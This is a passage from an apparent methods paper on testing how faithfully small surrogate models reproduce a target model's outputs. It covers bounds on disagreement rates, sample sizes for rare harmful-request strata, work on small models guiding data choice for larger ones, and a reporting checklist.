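| 99% | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Accurate models make few errors, so each shared error has a large effect, and the formula itself becomes unreliable at 99% accuracy.

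Klein and colleagues recalculated the results of the earlier study, which had compared 52 networks with people. People's mistakes still resembled other people's more than any network's did. But every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours', so the data couldn't establish the networks' exact order. The original ranking had an average Kendall's tau of 0.88 with the rankings from bootstrap samples, so resampling reversed about 6% of the pairs on average.

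The ranking on Brain-Score was even less certain, since any of the top ten networks except the first could have been second best. Klein and colleagues had to simulate the individual responses because Brain-Score doesn't store them, so these intervals are rougher. Publishing the output for every input would have made the simulation unnecessary.

#### What zero disagreements can prove

Sometimes a test finds no disagreements at all. If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of seeing none in n random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that the result leaves plausible:

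p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If testers find no disagreements in 3,000 random inputs, they can use the rule of three to conclude with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below about 0.1%. In a service with a million requests a month, that rate still allows up to about 1,000 disagreements a month.

The limit applies only to the distribution the testers sampled. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, 3,000 random requests will include only about 15 harmful ones. Even if there are no disagreements among those 15, the disagreement rate on harmful requests could still be as high as 18%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 harmful requests without a disagreement, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

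#### Sample size for a rare stratum

Checking the threshold in the cost example requires more data, because it concerns only failures, the harmful requests that the target answers. If a surrogate repeats about 95% of these failures, estimating that share to within three percentage points takes about 200 failures. The target fails on 15% of harmful requests, so testers would need about 1,350 harmful requests to find 200 failures. Collecting those harmful requests from ordinary traffic would mean sampling about 270,000 requests.

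Even then, a surrogate with a true rate of 95% would have only about an even chance of getting an interval entirely above 92%. Testers who want a good surrogate to pass should plan for at least twice as many failures. Rejecting a bad surrogate takes far fewer failures. The original test had only 60, and the surrogate repeated 30 of them, which gives an interval of about 38% to 62%, far below 92%.

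Medical researchers also collect extra cases of rare conditions. Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, deliberately included more biopsies with two uncommon diagnoses than doctors would normally see. Pathologists often disagree on these diagnoses, and the disagreements can affect treatment. The researchers planned to adjust for how common each diagnosis is when they analysed the results.

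### When averages are enough

Many decisions depend only on an average. A developer choosing between two training datasets may want to know which will produce the better model overall, not how either model will answer a particular question. Comparing averages also doesn't require paired outputs, which may be impossible to get if a company has retired a model or published only its benchmark results.

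Averages also reduce noise. If a chatbot refuses borderline requests half of the time, a single run on one such request is weak evidence of how it usually handles that request. Running it once on each of 2,500 such requests gives the average refusal rate to within about two percentage points. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce models that answer many questions differently but have almost the same average score. Counting changed answers would exaggerate the difference between those models for someone who cares only about overall performance.

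#### Small models that predict large ones

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether small language models can be used to predict how a change in training data will affect a larger one. They trained models of several sizes on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and computer documentation, then measured each model's loss on six sets of test text. Loss is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. For each test set, they checked whether the training data that gave small models a lower loss also did so for a 760-million-parameter model.

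The losses were usually highly correlated, even for small models that took 175 times less computing power to train. For models that took 370 times less, the correlation was noticeably weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

The correlation could be high even when the small models did no better than random guessing, as on HellaSwag, where models choose the best ending for a passage, and COPA, a test of cause and effect. Loss can improve without a change in accuracy. If better training data raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 24% while a wrong answer stays at 30%, the model still answers incorrectly, but its loss falls from 1.61 to 1.43, which shows that the data helped.

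These results are strong evidence that a surrogate doesn't need to match its target's accuracy to make useful predictions. Earlier examples showed that matching accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity either. A small model that guesses at random would predict the large model's answers very poorly, but it can still help a developer choose training data.

Correlation is an appropriate measure for a developer who uses a small model to choose a dataset for a large one. If the small model's loss is always higher than the large model's by the same amount, the best dataset for one is also the best for the other. Bland and Altman objected that correlation ignores constant differences between two instruments, but such differences don't affect this developer's choice.

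The relationship also often held for individual test examples. On most HellaSwag questions, the datasets that improved the small model's loss also tended to improve the large model's loss. The relationship was weaker on SQuAD. This is a paired result, but it compares the effects of changing the training data, so it doesn't imply that the two models give the same answers.

#### How far to trust the correlation

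The ten datasets differed greatly, and one consisted of examples chosen to make models worse. As with tasks of varied difficulty, large differences between datasets can produce a high correlation even if results from small models can't distinguish similar datasets. Ten is also a small sample, so a correlation of 0.9 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.98.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, got less encouraging results with 23 datasets, some of which were variants of the same collection. They compared small models with larger ones, tuning the larger models' training settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would. When the small models used standard learning rates (which control how much a model changes at each training step), the rank correlation was below 0.75. In one comparison, a slight increase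 in the learning rate reversed which of two datasets looked better.

Lowering the learning rate, often to 10 to 100 times below the usual value, raised the correlation above 0.92. At these rates, the small models presumably learned less and performed worse. If so, making the surrogates less accurate made them better at ranking datasets, which is further evidence against requiring matched accuracy.

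Wang and colleagues also measured how much worse a developer's final model could be if the developer relied on small models to choose datasets. A developer might use the small models to choose the three most promising datasets, train a large model on each, and keep the best. What they call regret is the difference in validation loss between that model and the one trained on the best dataset available. With standard learning rates and only a few datasets chosen, regret could exceed 0.25. Regret is more useful than correlation here because confusing two nearly identical datasets barely affects the final model, while missing a much better dataset can make it considerably worse.

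An average is enough when the decision depends on that average, the test population resembles the one that matters, and the options differ about as much as those in the test.

### What to report

In 2011, Jan Kottner and colleagues published GRRAS, a 15-item checklist for agreement studies in medicine. Its items include how researchers chose the sample size and whether raters worked independently. Oster and colleagues found it useful but suggested that studies also describe the population in more detail and explain how researchers established the correct diagnosis. Gerke and colleagues recommend settling the main questions about design and analysis before collecting data.

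An adapted list for surrogates could ask researchers to report:

1. The claim or decision that the surrogate will support, the largest acceptable disagreement, and the reason for that limit. They should set the limit before testing.
2. The versions of both models, the dates of the tests, and any settings that affect randomness.
3. Where the test inputs came from, how the researchers sampled them, and whether they used any of them to build the surrogate.
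4. The number of inputs in each stratum, the number of runs per input, and how they chose these numbers.
5. The rule for deciding that two outputs match, and whether the person or model applying it knew which output came from the target.
6. The source of the correct answers, if the analysis uses accuracy or error consistency.
7. The full table of agreements and disagreements for each stratum, or a plot of the differences for numerical outputs.
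8. The name and confidence interval of every agreement statistic, with the floors and ceilings measured on the same inputs.
9. Both models' outputs on every input, unless privacy or safety prevents publication.
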